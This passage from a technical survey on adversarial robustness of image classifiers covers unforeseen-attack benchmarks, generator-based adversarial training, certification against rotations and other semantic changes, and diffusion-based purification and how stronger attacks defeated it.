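PAT's advantage is smaller over a network trained on the attacks it will face. On CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues trained such a network on whichever of four known attacks did the most damage to each image. It withstood all four attacks on 21.4% of images, compared with 21.9% for self-measured PAT and 27.8% for PAT with AlexNet. The AlexNet version classified only 71.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 84.0% for the network trained on the known attacks. PAT took a quarter of the training time, and on ImageNet-100 training on the known attacks required too much computation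 to run.

The most troubling result for PAT is in the last column of the table, where LPA defeats the PAT classifiers on nearly every image. LPA stays within an LPIPS limit, just as the training images are meant to. PAT therefore improves robustness to several narrower attacks but provides very little under the broad threat model it was designed for.

Pictures made by a concept-based attack would mostly fall outside the perceptual threat model, which Laidlaw and colleagues distinguish from the unrestricted one. LPIPS compares activations position by position, so moving a corgi to the other side of the picture generally produces a large distance.

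### ImageNet-UA and unforeseen attacks

A defence trained on one attack may work well only against that attack. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a test for this problem. It uses six attacks that designers promise not to train on. One limits the total size of all pixel changes (the L1 norm), one warps the picture, and one alters its JPEG-compressed form. The other three cover parts of the picture with fog, snowflakes or striped patterns, which the attacker adjusts to mislead the classifier. Snow adjusted this way can be lighter than random snow and still cause more errors.

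Accuracies under different attacks are hard to average, because some attacks are simply stronger. Kang and colleagues therefore divide a classifier's accuracy by the best accuracy that adversarial training against the same attack achieves:

UAR(A) = 100 × Σₖ Acc(A, εₖ) / Σₖ ATA(A, εₖ)

Acc is the tested classifier's accuracy under attack A at strength εₖ, ATA is the accuracy of the specially trained classifiers, and the sums are over six strengths. If the specially trained classifiers average 60% under snow and the tested classifier averages 30%, its UAR for snow is 50. The overall score, mUAR, is the mean UAR over the six attacks.

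| Training on ImageNet-100 | Unaltered images | UAR, L-infinity | mUAR, six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, ε = 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, ε = 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, ε = 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L-infinity and L2 together (ε = 16 and 4,800) | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Norm-bounded training helps a good deal against other kinds of attack, but a larger limit is not always better. When Kang and colleagues raised the L-infinity limit from 4 to 32, the score against L-infinity attacks rose by 16 points, but the score against unforeseen attacks fell by more than 10. Testing only against L-infinity attacks would have favoured the classifier that was worse against unforeseen ones. Training on both the L-infinity and L2 norms at once took twice the computation of L2 training and added 0.2 points.

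Some methods that use no adversarial examples also helped. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits, raised the mUAR of a ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly raised its accuracy on unaltered images. Training a larger network on about a billion extra images raised mUAR less, from 13.4 to 19.0. These gains are far smaller than those from L2 training, but neither method reduced accuracy on unaltered images.

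Even the best mUAR is only about half of what a defender could achieve by knowing each attack beforehand, and L2 training did not substantially improve robustness to fog. The test is also lenient in that each attack had to produce a randomly chosen wrong class rather than any wrong class. All six attacks start from an existing photograph, so a high score would show that a classifier copes with unfamiliar distortions of a picture, not that it withstands a concept-based attack, which supplies a different picture.

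Work since then has mostly focused on changes that people cannot see, according to the position paper *Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024). The paper describes a method that combines LPIPS-based training with a regulariser, a term added to the loss to discourage large changes in the network's response. Strengthening the regulariser improves robustness to unforeseen attacks but lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The paper also finds little theory to predict which attacks a defence will generalise to. Huang and colleagues' 2026 ImageNet network generalises partly from L-infinity to L2 changes, but both are measured with pixel norms.

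### Training on images from a generator

A generative model can produce larger changes, such as a thicker pen stroke or a different camera angle. The defender encodes each training image, searches nearby latent codes for one whose decoded image fools the classifier, and trains on that image.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, wrote this as

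min over w of Σₙ max over ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η of L(f(dec(zₙ + ζ); w), yₙ)

where w stands for the classifier's parameters, zₙ is the latent code of the nth training image, ζ is the change to that code, and dec is the decoder that turns codes into images. They set η to 0.3. To keep the label constant, they trained a separate encoder and decoder for each class. They tested the idea on EMNIST, an enlarged relative of MNIST, on Fashion-MNIST, on small CelebA portraits and on FONTS, a set of rotated and stretched letters that they generated themselves.

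Stutz and colleagues' main finding is that attacks that change an image's latent code expose the same kind of error as an ordinary test. The altered images stay near the manifold of realistic images, so they could have appeared in a test set and been misclassified there. Ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, almost at right angles to it. As the number of training images increased from 250 to 40,000, the test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack fell together, while the success rate of ordinary pixel attacks hardly changed.

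If these images are ordinary errors found by a search, training on them should improve ordinary accuracy. It clearly did on FONTS, where Stutz and colleagues knew the exact process that generates the letters, and the improvement was largest when there were few training images. The benefit was still significant on EMNIST but shrank on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, where their generators imitated the images less well. Replacing the generator with a short list of known harmless changes (shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating) restored the benefit on EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

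On-manifold training does not replace training on pixel changes. When Stutz and colleagues combined the two, the classifier was more accurate on ordinary images but less robust to pixel attacks than one trained on pixel changes alone. They still dispute that accuracy and robustness must conflict, because training on pixel changes could match the accuracy of ordinary training when it used about 1.5 to 2 times as many images.

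### StyleGAN images and two versions of robustness

Later work used better generators. *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) uses StyleGAN, whose latent variables separate coarse properties from fine ones. In bedroom images, the top layers control the camera's viewpoint, the middle layers the furniture, and the bottom layers colours and materials. The attack generates a picture and adjusts these variables until the classifier misclassifies the picture, usually within two to ten steps. The classifier then trains on equal numbers of ordinary and adversarial images. The training set excludes pictures that need more than ten steps, because they tend to look unrealistic.

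An earlier StyleGAN method by Gowal and colleagues had also improved accuracy on unaltered images. Poursaeed and colleagues, who as rivals had an interest in finding fault, object that the method requires a latent code for every training image, uses only the finer latent variables, and was demonstrated only on small images. They add that on a coloured version of MNIST it could do worse than picking generated images at random.

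The results below are for sorting scenes from LSUN, a collection of photographs, into ten classes. "Generator" refers to the StyleGAN attack itself.

| Training | Unaltered | Generator | PGD | Spatial | Recolouring | Perceptual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN images | 89.5% | 78.4% | 39.4% | 47.8% | 52.3% | 28.9% |
| PGD | 81.2% | 6.3% | 56.7% | 5.1% | 37.9% | 2.8% |
| PAT | 72.4% | 18.3% | 40.1% | 46.3% | 42.5% | 30.1% |

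An ordinary classifier scored 88.9% on unaltered images and 0.0% under the generator attack. A classifier trained with PGD scored only 6.3% under the same attack, which is more evidence that training on pixel changes does not carry over to changes of viewpoint or furniture.

Poursaeed and colleagues claim the best robustness to unseen attacks, with a mean of 42.1% against 36.5% for PAT, but the two means cover different attacks. PAT's mean includes the generator attack, on which PAT does badly, and leaves out the perceptual attack it trained on. On the three attacks neither method used in training, the means are 46.5% and 43.0%, and most of that gap comes from recolouring. Their method's clearer advantage over PAT is its 17-point lead on unaltered images.

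If the test images were left over from attacks on the original classifier, the 78.4% would measure only how well the new classifier handles old attacks. It is unclear whether Poursaeed and colleagues reused those images or generated new ones for each classifier. The low scores of the other defences suggest new ones, since images generated to fool one classifier usually transfer poorly to others. Even a new attack of about ten small steps would be a mild test, because an attacker can take more steps or train another generator.

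In an earlier version of the work, *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019), Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues also tested their images on a randomized-smoothing classifier like Cohen and colleagues'. Its accuracy fell from 63.1% to 37.8% on images with changed fine detail and to 21.7% on images with changed style. They describe this as breaking a certified defence, but the certificates never covered images so far from the originals.

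### Does the training cost ordinary accuracy?

The evidence seems to conflict. Poursaeed and colleagues gained about half a point by training on StyleGAN images, but lost more than a point on every collection when they trained on images from Song and colleagues' attack instead. The table also shows the share of generated images to which people gave the intended label. For Song and colleagues' method, this share comes from their own attacks on adversarially trained networks.

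| Images used in training | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Intended label, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues' method, MNIST | 99.5% | 98.2% | 85.2% |
| Song and colleagues' method, SVHN | 97.8% | 96.4% | 84.2% |
| Song and colleagues' method, CelebA | 98.0% | 96.9% | 91.1% |
| StyleGAN, LSUN | 88.9% | 89.5% | 99.2% |
| StyleGAN, CelebA-HQ | 95.7% | 96.2% | not tested |

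Wrong labels are a likely reason for the losses. If people see something other than a 3 in one of every seven generated "3"s, training on all of them with the label 3 teaches the classifier many errors. Fewer than one in a hundred of the LSUN images made with StyleGAN had this problem. Poursaeed and colleagues give a related explanation, that Song and colleagues' images look less realistic. In the on-manifold experiments, the benefit also shrank as the generators got worse, which supports this explanation. The gains are small enough that confirming them would require repeated training runs.

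Zhang and colleagues expect that training on concept-based images would reduce accuracy. The effect would probably depend on how reliably the images keep their labels. In their user study, people accepted more of the images selected by the conservative rule than of those selected by the aggressive rule. An acceptable image of the same dog should still have the right class label, so the conservative images look much safer to train on, although they may also be less useful.

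### A generator that adapts to the defence

The most discouraging result for this approach comes from *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2019). Song and colleagues had left the generator fixed, but Dunn and colleagues retrain it to produce images that look real and fool one particular classifier. People gave the intended label to 80% of the images that fooled Wong and Kolter's certified MNIST network.

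They then tried to defend a network of Mądry and colleagues' design by training it in rounds.

1. Start from the original generator and tune it against the current classifier for 5,000 steps.
2. Generate 80,000 images and add them to a growing pool.
3. Train the classifier on the pool until it gets almost all of the images right.
4. Reset the generator and begin again.

After 30 rounds, the classifier had trained on well over two million such images, but more than 80% of the newly tuned generator's output still fooled it. By contrast, 300 training steps were enough to defend effectively against Song and colleagues' attack. Dunn and colleagues conclude that a fixed generator soon stops exposing new errors, whereas a generator that can change is unlikely to stop.

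This conclusion fits Poursaeed and colleagues' success, since their StyleGAN also stayed fixed. But the two defences that Dunn and colleagues compare differ in more than the generator. Against Song and colleagues' attack, the classifier received new adversarial images at every step, as in PGD training. Against the adaptive attack, it trained for a long time on stored images while the generator stayed fixed, so each round ended with the attacker adapting to the newly trained classifier. A fairer comparison would tune the generator continually as the classifier learns.

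The images may also have been less realistic than those people had checked. During tuning, a setting called the attack rate determines how often a step rewards fooling the classifier as well as realism. A higher rate yields more successful attacks but less realistic pictures. Dunn and colleagues used a rate of 0.1 for the images that people labelled and 0.4 in the training rounds, and they report no human check of the images made at the higher rate. Some unknown share of the 80% may therefore be images that no longer show the intended digit. If so, the classifier was not wrong about them, and training on them with the intended label would have done harm.

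The experiment showed that training a classifier on past attacks gave little protection from the next one. It does not settle whether adversarial training can work against an adaptive generator if the defender removes mislabelled images and keeps updating the classifier in response.

### Ignoring changes that matter

Training a classifier to ignore changes can go too far. If a change turns a 4 into a 9 and the classifier still answers "4", it has made the opposite mistake, called excessive invariance. Kang and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Jacobsen and others, who attribute this failure to norm-bounded robustness itself in the paper's title.

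The problem is unavoidable at large limits. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a plain mid-grey picture lies within an L-infinity distance of 0.5 of every possible image, so a classifier that gave the same label to everything within 0.5 of any image would have to give every image the same label. Smaller limits cause the same problem on a smaller scale. If a bright stroke differs from its background by at most 2ε, an attacker can erase it by darkening the stroke and brightening the background by up to ε each. At ε = 0.3, the limit Mądry and colleagues used on MNIST, this works for any stroke with a contrast of up to 0.6. Where such a stroke distinguishes one digit from another, a classifier robust at that limit must ignore it and will get one of the two digits wrong.

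A set M(x) based on meaning is supposed to exclude images whose label has changed. Stutz and colleagues therefore require that an on-manifold adversarial example's original class remain the most probable one under the true distribution of images. Nobody can compute that distribution, so in practice they rely on the generator to preserve the class. But their class-specific generators sometimes produced irregular letters, and a change to a handwritten 8 could remove its tail.

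Faces are a more worrying case. Poursaeed and colleagues trained a classifier to sort portraits into male and female, and note that their attack sometimes removed men's beards or made women's faces more masculine. The training labels stayed the same, so a classifier trained on such pictures learns to disregard some of the features that people use to tell men from women. The workers who checked labels saw only LSUN images, so it is unknown how often people would have labelled the altered portraits differently. The retrained classifier's 83.6% accuracy on adversarial portraits could partly reflect it giving the original labels to faces that people would now label differently.

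The tests in this area cannot detect excessive invariance, because they count an answer as correct whenever the label stays the same. A classifier can raise its score by ignoring more changes to an image, as long as its accuracy on ordinary images does not fall. Detecting excessive invariance requires pairs of similar pictures that people assign to different classes.

### Training on concept-based images

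The training methods above all predate Zhang and colleagues' concept-based attack, so their published tests do not include it. Zhang and colleagues attacked four defended classifiers but described none of them as trained on concept-based images. Their results therefore do not show whether such training would help against a new attack.

The attack is too slow to use in a training loop. It needs about 75 seconds per image, so making one adversarial image for each of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images would take about three years on a single machine, not including eight hours of fine-tuning per object. A defender could instead generate a smaller pool once and reuse it, but a reused pool failed in Dunn and colleagues' experiment.

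Training is less certain to fail against Zhang and colleagues' attack, because their diffusion model stays fixed during the attack, like Song and colleagues' generator, against which training worked quickly. But an attacker can switch to an object that the defender never used. A classifier trained on one corgi in a thousand settings might still fail on another corgi, or on a teapot. A convincing test would therefore rerun the attack on new objects after training and have people label the resulting images.

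## Can robustness to such changes be guaranteed?

Certificates for pixel changes cover only a small distance around one image, so they leave out most changes that keep its meaning. Adding 0.2 to every value of a 224-by-224 photograph makes it visibly brighter and moves it an L2 distance of about 78, while the largest certified radius that Cohen and colleagues reported for ImageNet was 3.

Although a brightness shift changes all 150,528 values, a single number describes it. Let φ(x, α) be the image x after a change with parameter α, such as a shift in brightness or an angle of rotation. A certificate for this change has to prove that

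f(φ(x, α)) = f(x) for every α in a range S

Testers can check every shift by a whole number of pixels, because there are finitely many, but they cannot check every angle between −30 and 30 degrees. For a continuous parameter like this, they can either bound the network's output over the whole range or add random noise to the parameter and take the classifier's most common prediction.

### Bounding the output over the range

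*Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes DeepG, a verifier by Balunović and colleagues. Given a range of rotation angles, DeepG constructs a region of pixel values that contains every image the rotation can produce. DeepPoly, an existing verifier, then checks the network's output over that region. The network is certified robust to those rotations of the image if the correct class has the highest score everywhere in the region.

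The region also contains images that no rotation could produce. For example, if an image is black except for one bright dot, rotating it moves the dot along an arc, and each pixel on the arc is bright at some angle. A verifier that records only the lowest and highest value of each pixel must therefore allow for an image in which the whole arc is bright. DeepG's linear constraints exclude some of these impossible images but not all.

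Certification gets harder as the range of rotations grows. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) reports that DeepG certified 62.5% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 10 degrees in either direction, but only 10.6% for rotations of up to 30 degrees. A verifier that used separate ranges for each pixel certified 20.2% and 0.0%, respectively.

Semantify-NN, from *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019), adds layers to the front of the network that compute the altered image from the transformation's parameters. Verifiers built for norm-bounded changes can then work with a small range of parameters instead of a range for every pixel. *OccRob* (2023) applies exact verification to patches that hide part of the image.

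*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) proposes a geometric verifier, and *Certified geometric robustness* (2026) presents Super-DeepG, a successor to DeepG. Super-DeepG certifies significantly more images than another verifier, FGV, on networks that were not specially trained for geometric changes.

### Adding noise to the parameter

Li and colleagues' method, transformation-specific smoothing (TSS), adapts randomized smoothing. For brightness changes, the noise is a single random number added to every pixel value.

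This works because brightness shifts add up. If the attacker shifts the image by b and the defender then adds a random shift e, the total shift is b + e. The attacker therefore only moves the centre of the defender's noise from 0 to b, and the formula for pixel smoothing applies with brightness in place of L2 distance. With only two classes, the radius simplifies to σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), where p_A is the probability of the most common label. For noise with σ = 0.2 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.2 × 1.28 = 0.256, so no brightness shift smaller than 0.256 in either direction can change the answer. On a 224-by-224 photograph, a shift of that size is an L2 distance of about 99.

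On ImageNet, Li and colleagues used noise of 0.4 to certify shifts of up to 0.4. The two-class formula then requires the network to give the same label to at least 84% of an image's noisy copies. The network met this requirement with the correct label for 70.0% of the test images. Its accuracy on unaltered images was only slightly lower than an ordinary network's (72.2% compared with 74.4%). The best attacks that Li and colleagues tried reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 18.4%.

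The proof covers pure addition, without the cut-off at 0 and 1 that image files apply to pixel values. If a pixel of 0.9 rises by 0.2, the file stores 1.0, and a later shift of −0.2 gives 0.8 instead of 0.9. Two successive shifts then no longer equal a single shift by their sum, so an attacker who saves an overexposed picture can produce an image outside the certified set. Semantify-NN accounts for this cut-off.

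Other changes also combine into a single change of the same kind. Two Gaussian blurs in a row equal one stronger blur, and two shifts equal one longer shift if the picture's edges are filled in by reflection. Li and colleagues also derive a certificate for blur, shift, brightness and contrast together.

### Why rotation is harder

After a rotation, most new pixel positions fall between old ones, so software blends the four nearest old values. Because of this blending, called bilinear interpolation, two small rotations produce a different image from one large rotation of the same total angle.

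A row of five pixels with values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 illustrates the problem. Moving the row half a pixel to the right with interpolation gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0. A second half-pixel move gives 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, but a single one-pixel move would have given 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. Similarly, a picture rotated twice by 15 degrees is blurrier than one rotated once by 30. If the attacker rotates a picture and the defender then adds a random rotation, the result is not the original picture rotated by the sum of the angles, so the argument used for brightness fails.

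Li and colleagues therefore add noise to the pixels instead of the angle:

1. Choose many evenly spaced angles across the range and rotate the picture to each.
2. Add random noise to the pixels of each rotated picture, and compute the L2 radius within which the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change. Let R be the smallest of these radii.
3. Compute an upper limit M on the L2 distance from any rotated picture in the range to the nearest of the chosen ones.
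4. If every chosen picture gets the correct label and M is less than R, the certificate covers the whole range.

To find M, they calculate how fast the distance between two rotated pictures can grow with the angle. They then measure the distance at a finer set of angles, which doesn't require running the classifier again. In one setting on CIFAR-10, they use 556 angles, with 200 finer ones in each gap.

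### Certified accuracies and their cost

The table gives certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certificate covering the whole range. The figures all come from Li and colleagues, who had an interest in their own method performing well. A dash means they give no figure.

| Change | Dataset | Range | TSS | DeepG | Semantify-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
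| Rotation | MNIST | ±50° | 97.4% | at most 85.8% (±30°) | at most 92.5% |
| Rotation | CIFAR-10 | ±30° | 63.6% | 10.6% | at most 49.4% |
| Rotation | ImageNet | ±30° | 30.4% | – | – |
| Scaling | CIFAR-10 | ±30% | 58.8% | 0.0% | – |
| Scaling | ImageNet | ±30% | 26.4% | – | – |
| Brightness and contrast | CIFAR-10 | ±40% | 82.4% | 0.0% (±30%) | – |
| Brightness and contrast | ImageNet | ±40% | 61.4% | – | – |

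The methods also offer different guarantees. DeepG's guarantee holds with certainty and applies to a network that runs once per picture. Each TSS certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong because it depends on sampling. It applies only to the smoothed classifier, which must run the network many times for each answer. Li and colleagues usually needed 200 to 2,000 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture.

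On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier used for the rotation guarantee got 46.2% of unaltered images right, 28 percentage points fewer than the ordinary network. Under the strongest rotation attacks that Li and colleagues tried, it kept 37.8% accuracy, while the ordinary network kept 37.0% with no defence. Under scaling attacks, the ordinary network did better, with 49.8% accuracy compared with 36.4% for the smoothed classifier. Li and colleagues explain that a single rotation or scaling is too weak to do much damage to an ImageNet network. When the attacker could also change the brightness by up to 20%, the ordinary network's accuracy under rotation fell to 21.2%, while the smoothed classifier kept 36.8%.

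Certifying against more kinds of change at once soon takes too much computation. If covering one parameter takes 500 sample points, a grid over two takes 250,000 and a grid over three takes 125 million. The classifier may need thousands of noisy copies at each point. Li and colleagues give this growth as a reason for mostly testing one or two changes at a time.

### Learning the set of changes from examples

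No formula computes what the far side of a corgi looks like from a photograph of its face. To certify such a change, someone has to supply a model that produces the new view. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, show how to learn a set of changes from pairs of pictures, one of which is an altered version of the other. They train a generator g that takes the original x and a short code z and produces an altered picture. The learned set is

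S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }

where ‖z‖ is the L2 norm of the code. A small ε allows only changes with codes near zero.

Wong and Kolter want this set to contain a close match for every real altered picture, and random codes to produce realistic changes fairly often. They prove that their type of generator, a conditional variational autoencoder, has both properties if it is trained well enough. They then apply randomized smoothing to the code.

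In one experiment, the generator learned 12 kinds of damage to CIFAR-10 pictures, including blur, fog, snow and JPEG compression. Half of the damaged pictures had codes with a norm below 3.9, and three-quarters had codes below 10.2. With the highest noise level, the smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 39.4% at radius 3.9 and 0% at radius 10.2. Certifying a picture at radius 10.2 would have required the classifier to give all 10,000 noisy copies the same label. A network adversarially trained on the same learned changes kept 66.1% accuracy under attack at radius 3.9 and 55.6% at 10.2, so Wong and Kolter could prove far less robustness than they observed in tests.

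The certified part of the set contains mostly mild damage. A radius of 3.9 includes most defocus blur and JPEG compression, but even a radius of 5 leaves out fog, frost and snow.

Wong and Kolter also learned changes of lighting from about a thousand real scenes, each photographed under 25 lights. The task was to label the material at every pixel, such as fabric or plastic. Their smoothed network labelled 30.7% of pixels correctly under changed lighting, and 12.4% correctly with a certificate that covered half of the lighting changes. Both figures are low, but the lighting changes came from photographs instead of a formula.

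The learned set only approximates the real changes. For the CIFAR-10 damage, the average error between a real damaged picture and its closest match in the set was 0.005. If this is a mean squared error on pixel values from 0 to 1, a typical pixel value is off by about 0.07, more than twice the usual limit of 8/255 on adversarial changes. A classifier could therefore misclassify real foggy pictures even if it classifies the generated ones correctly.

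These certificates are also difficult to use because the smoothing procedure adds noise to the code and then applies the generator to the original picture, but a deployed classifier receives only the attacker's altered picture. It would have to apply the generator to that picture, and two learned changes in a row don't necessarily equal one change with the summed code. The proof doesn't remove this obstacle, which also arises with rotation.

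### Certifying a path through a generator

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, certify an ordinary network on a generator's output, which avoids this difficulty. They use an autoencoder trained on small CelebA portraits. It encodes a portrait and its mirror image as two codes, e₁ and e₂, and decodes points on the straight line between them:

e = e₁ + t · (e₂ − e₁), with t between 0 and 1

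The decoded pictures show the head turning from one side to the other. Mirman and colleagues want to prove that a second network, which detects attributes such as baldness, gives the same output for every picture in this sequence.

Verifiers like DeepPoly are of little use here because they rely on convex regions. A convex region that contains two pictures also contains their pixel-by-pixel average. If the pictures show a face turned left and the same face turned right, the average shows both views superimposed. Misclassifying that image may not matter, but the verifier can't certify the region unless the network classifies the image correctly.

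ApproxLine, a verifier by Mirman and colleagues, follows the line itself through the network. A network of ReLU units turns a straight line into a chain of straight pieces, because the line bends wherever a unit switches on or off. Following every piece exactly soon exhausts the computer's memory, so ApproxLine replaces groups of small pieces with boxes that contain them and keeps the longer pieces exact. It can also calculate bounds on the share of the line where the network's answer stays the same.

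For one portrait, at least 32 of the 40 attributes provably stayed the same throughout the turn. In another test, Mirman and colleagues moved a code in the direction that adds a moustache, and 30 attributes provably stayed the same, including "bald" and "young". The "no beard" detector's output stayed the same on 83.52% to 83.53% of the path. Whether it should have stayed the same throughout depends on whether people count a moustache as a beard, which cannot be determined from the proof. The verifier is called GenProve in the later version of the work, *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021).

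*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023), by Yuan, Wang and Su, extends the idea to many kinds of change, each represented as a direction in a generator's latent space. For rotated and shifted MNIST digits, their method's ranges of pixel values were about 40% narrower than DeepG's. It also took 0.2 seconds per picture rather than DeepG's 2, although it used a graphics processor and DeepG did not. But their generator, trained on digits, only imitates rotation, whereas DeepG's region contains every true rotation.

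### What a proof over a generator leaves out

A certificate of this kind proves that a classifier gives one label to every picture g(z, x) whose code z lies in the certified set. It does not cover pictures that need a code outside the set, or that the generator cannot produce at all. Mirman and colleagues' autoencoders use codes of 32 or 64 numbers to make pictures of 12,288 values, so almost any small change to the pixels gives a picture the generator cannot make. A certificate for a line covers even less, because most small changes to a code move it off the line.

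An attacker can therefore add a little pixel noise to a certified picture or use another generator. Li and colleagues address the noise, at least for simple transformations. On ImageNet, they certified 26.6% of images against a rotation of up to 30 degrees, a 20% brightness change and a further pixel change of up to 0.05 in L2 norm. That pixel change is small, equal to changing a single pixel value by about 13 brightness levels.

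The certificate also protects an image's meaning only if the original label is still correct for every picture in the set. Song and colleagues generated images meant to be 1s to fool the certified classifier of Raghunathan and colleagues, but people judged that about half of them were not 1s. A certificate covering all the images generated as 1s would have guaranteed that the classifier wrongly labelled the ones people rejected as "1".

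### Pose, viewpoint and background

None of these certificates covers the changes in pose, viewpoint and background that a concept-based attack uses. DeepG and TSS handle rotation within the image plane, so the same side of the corgi stays visible and the background rotates with it. Wong and Kolter's generator models image corruption and lighting changes. Mirman and colleagues come closest by certifying a head turn, but only along a single path for a single small portrait, with an autoencoder approximating the views in between.

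Learned perturbation sets could in principle be extended to pose, since they need only pairs of pictures. A defender could photograph many objects from many angles and train a generator on the pairs. Backgrounds don't have the natural limits that poses do, because almost anything can appear behind an object.

The generators tested by Wong and Kolter and by Mirman and colleagues were also much simpler than the attacker's diffusion model. A diffusion model runs a large network many times to make one picture, so a verifier's bounds can loosen over many more layers. Smoothing avoids those bounds but needs many samples. If a model took one second per picture, the 10,000 samples that Wong and Kolter used for each certificate would take almost three hours.

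A statistical guarantee would be easier to obtain. A defender could sample pictures from a model of the corgi and estimate, with a stated confidence, how often the classifier errs. But this protects only against an attacker who samples pictures at random and doesn't choose among them. Even if the error rate were one in a thousand, an attacker who sampled a thousand pictures would have a 63% chance of finding an error. A concept-based attack searches much more efficiently because it uses the classifier's gradient.

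## Can a system clean, detect or refuse these images?

A defender who cannot make the classifier robust can still add safeguards around it. Before classification, a purifier tries to remove whatever the attacker added to the picture. A detector flags suspicious pictures, and a classifier that can abstain declines to label them. Researchers developed most of these methods for small changes to real photographs, but a generated picture has no clean original to restore and need not look suspicious.

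### How DiffPure cleans an image

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, the best-known purifier of this type. It uses an existing diffusion model and leaves the classifier unchanged:

1. Take the incoming image xₐ, whether or not someone has attacked it.
2. Mix it with random Gaussian noise ε, giving x(t\*) = √α · xₐ + √(1 − α) · ε. The setting t\*, between 0 and 1, fixes α and so the amount of noise.
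3. Let the diffusion model remove the noise step by step, drawing fresh random numbers at each step.
4. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues mostly used t\* = 0.1. With the usual noise schedule, this keeps about 95% of each pixel value and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.16 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale. That is about five times the usual limit of 8/255 on an attacker's changes, so the noise largely masks them. The outline of a ship or a dog survives, and the diffusion model regenerates the fine detail.

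The choice of t\* is a compromise. Nie and colleagues prove that as noise is added, the KL divergence between the distributions of attacked and clean images never increases. But too much noise also removes the picture's content, and the model may then draw something else.

A second theorem gives an upper limit on the distance between the purified image and the clean original. The limit is the size of the attack plus two terms that grow with t\*, so it is never smaller than the attack. For a CIFAR-10 image at t\* = 0.1, the first added term alone is more than seven times the largest L2 norm possible for an attack within 8/255. The theorem describes how noise can damage an image, but it does not guarantee that the classifier will classify the purified image correctly.

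### Reported robustness

Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure achieved 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at the 8/255 limit, and 89.02% on unaltered images. The best adversarially trained network of the same design without extra data achieved 65.24% under attack. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and a limit of 4/255, DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 40.93%, compared with 37.89% for the best adversarially trained competitor.

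DiffPure's main attraction was that defenders could use it without knowing the attack beforehand. In a comparison on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50, it kept 70.0% accuracy under L-infinity attacks, 70.9% under L2 attacks and 55.0% under an attack that slightly warps the picture. Laidlaw and colleagues' perceptual adversarial training kept 30.2%, 34.9% and 46.4% against the same attacks.

Nie and colleagues report that DiffPure's purification is too slow for real-time use and that it cannot defend against colour changes, because diffusion models are sensitive to colour. The colour limitation matters for meaningful attacks, since recolouring alone defeated the adversarially trained network that Hosseini and Poovendran tested.

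### What better attacks left of it

To attack the whole system, an attacker has to trace the gradient of the classifier's loss back through every denoising step to the incoming image. *DiffAttack* (2023), an attack on purifiers with the same name as the photograph-editing attack discussed earlier, lists three obstacles to this: vanishing or exploding gradients, the memory required, and randomness.

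Many earlier tests avoided the problem by computing the gradient as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. This is one form of the substitution technique that Athalye and colleagues used on shattered gradients. The approximation works for a light blur or JPEG compression, but *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that it fails for diffusion purifiers because they substantially change even clean pictures.

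Nie and colleagues used the more demanding adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation instead of storing every step. The result is exact in theory, but Lee and Kim (2023) point out in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* that in practice it depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver. They instead removed the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, which needs little enough memory to compute the gradient directly. The attacker uses this shortened purifier to find the changes, then tests them on the full one.

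Lee and Kim combined these gradients with PGD, running 200 steps and averaging the gradient over 20 random samples at each step. This attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 46.84%, compared with 74.38% under PGD with the adjoint method. The choice of attack also mattered, since accuracy was still 63.60% under AutoAttack with the same gradients.

Other purifiers lost even more accuracy. The middle column below gives accuracy under the older substitution attack, and the last column gives it under the stronger of PGD and AutoAttack with direct gradients. DISCO does not use a diffusion model.

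| Purifier | Substituted gradients | Direct gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| DISCO | 47.18% | 0.00% |

A later evaluation, in *ADBM* (2024), supports Lee and Kim's. It tested a version of DiffPure with a reported accuracy of 71.29%, and measured 51.13% with Lee and Kim's method and 45.83% with a stronger attack. The last figure is about what Mądry and colleagues' network kept in 2017, although under a different attack. DiffPure had therefore seemed to beat adversarial training at this limit only because the testing was weak. Its L2 result held up much better. At a limit of 0.5, Lee and Kim measured 79.45%, close to the 78.58% originally reported.

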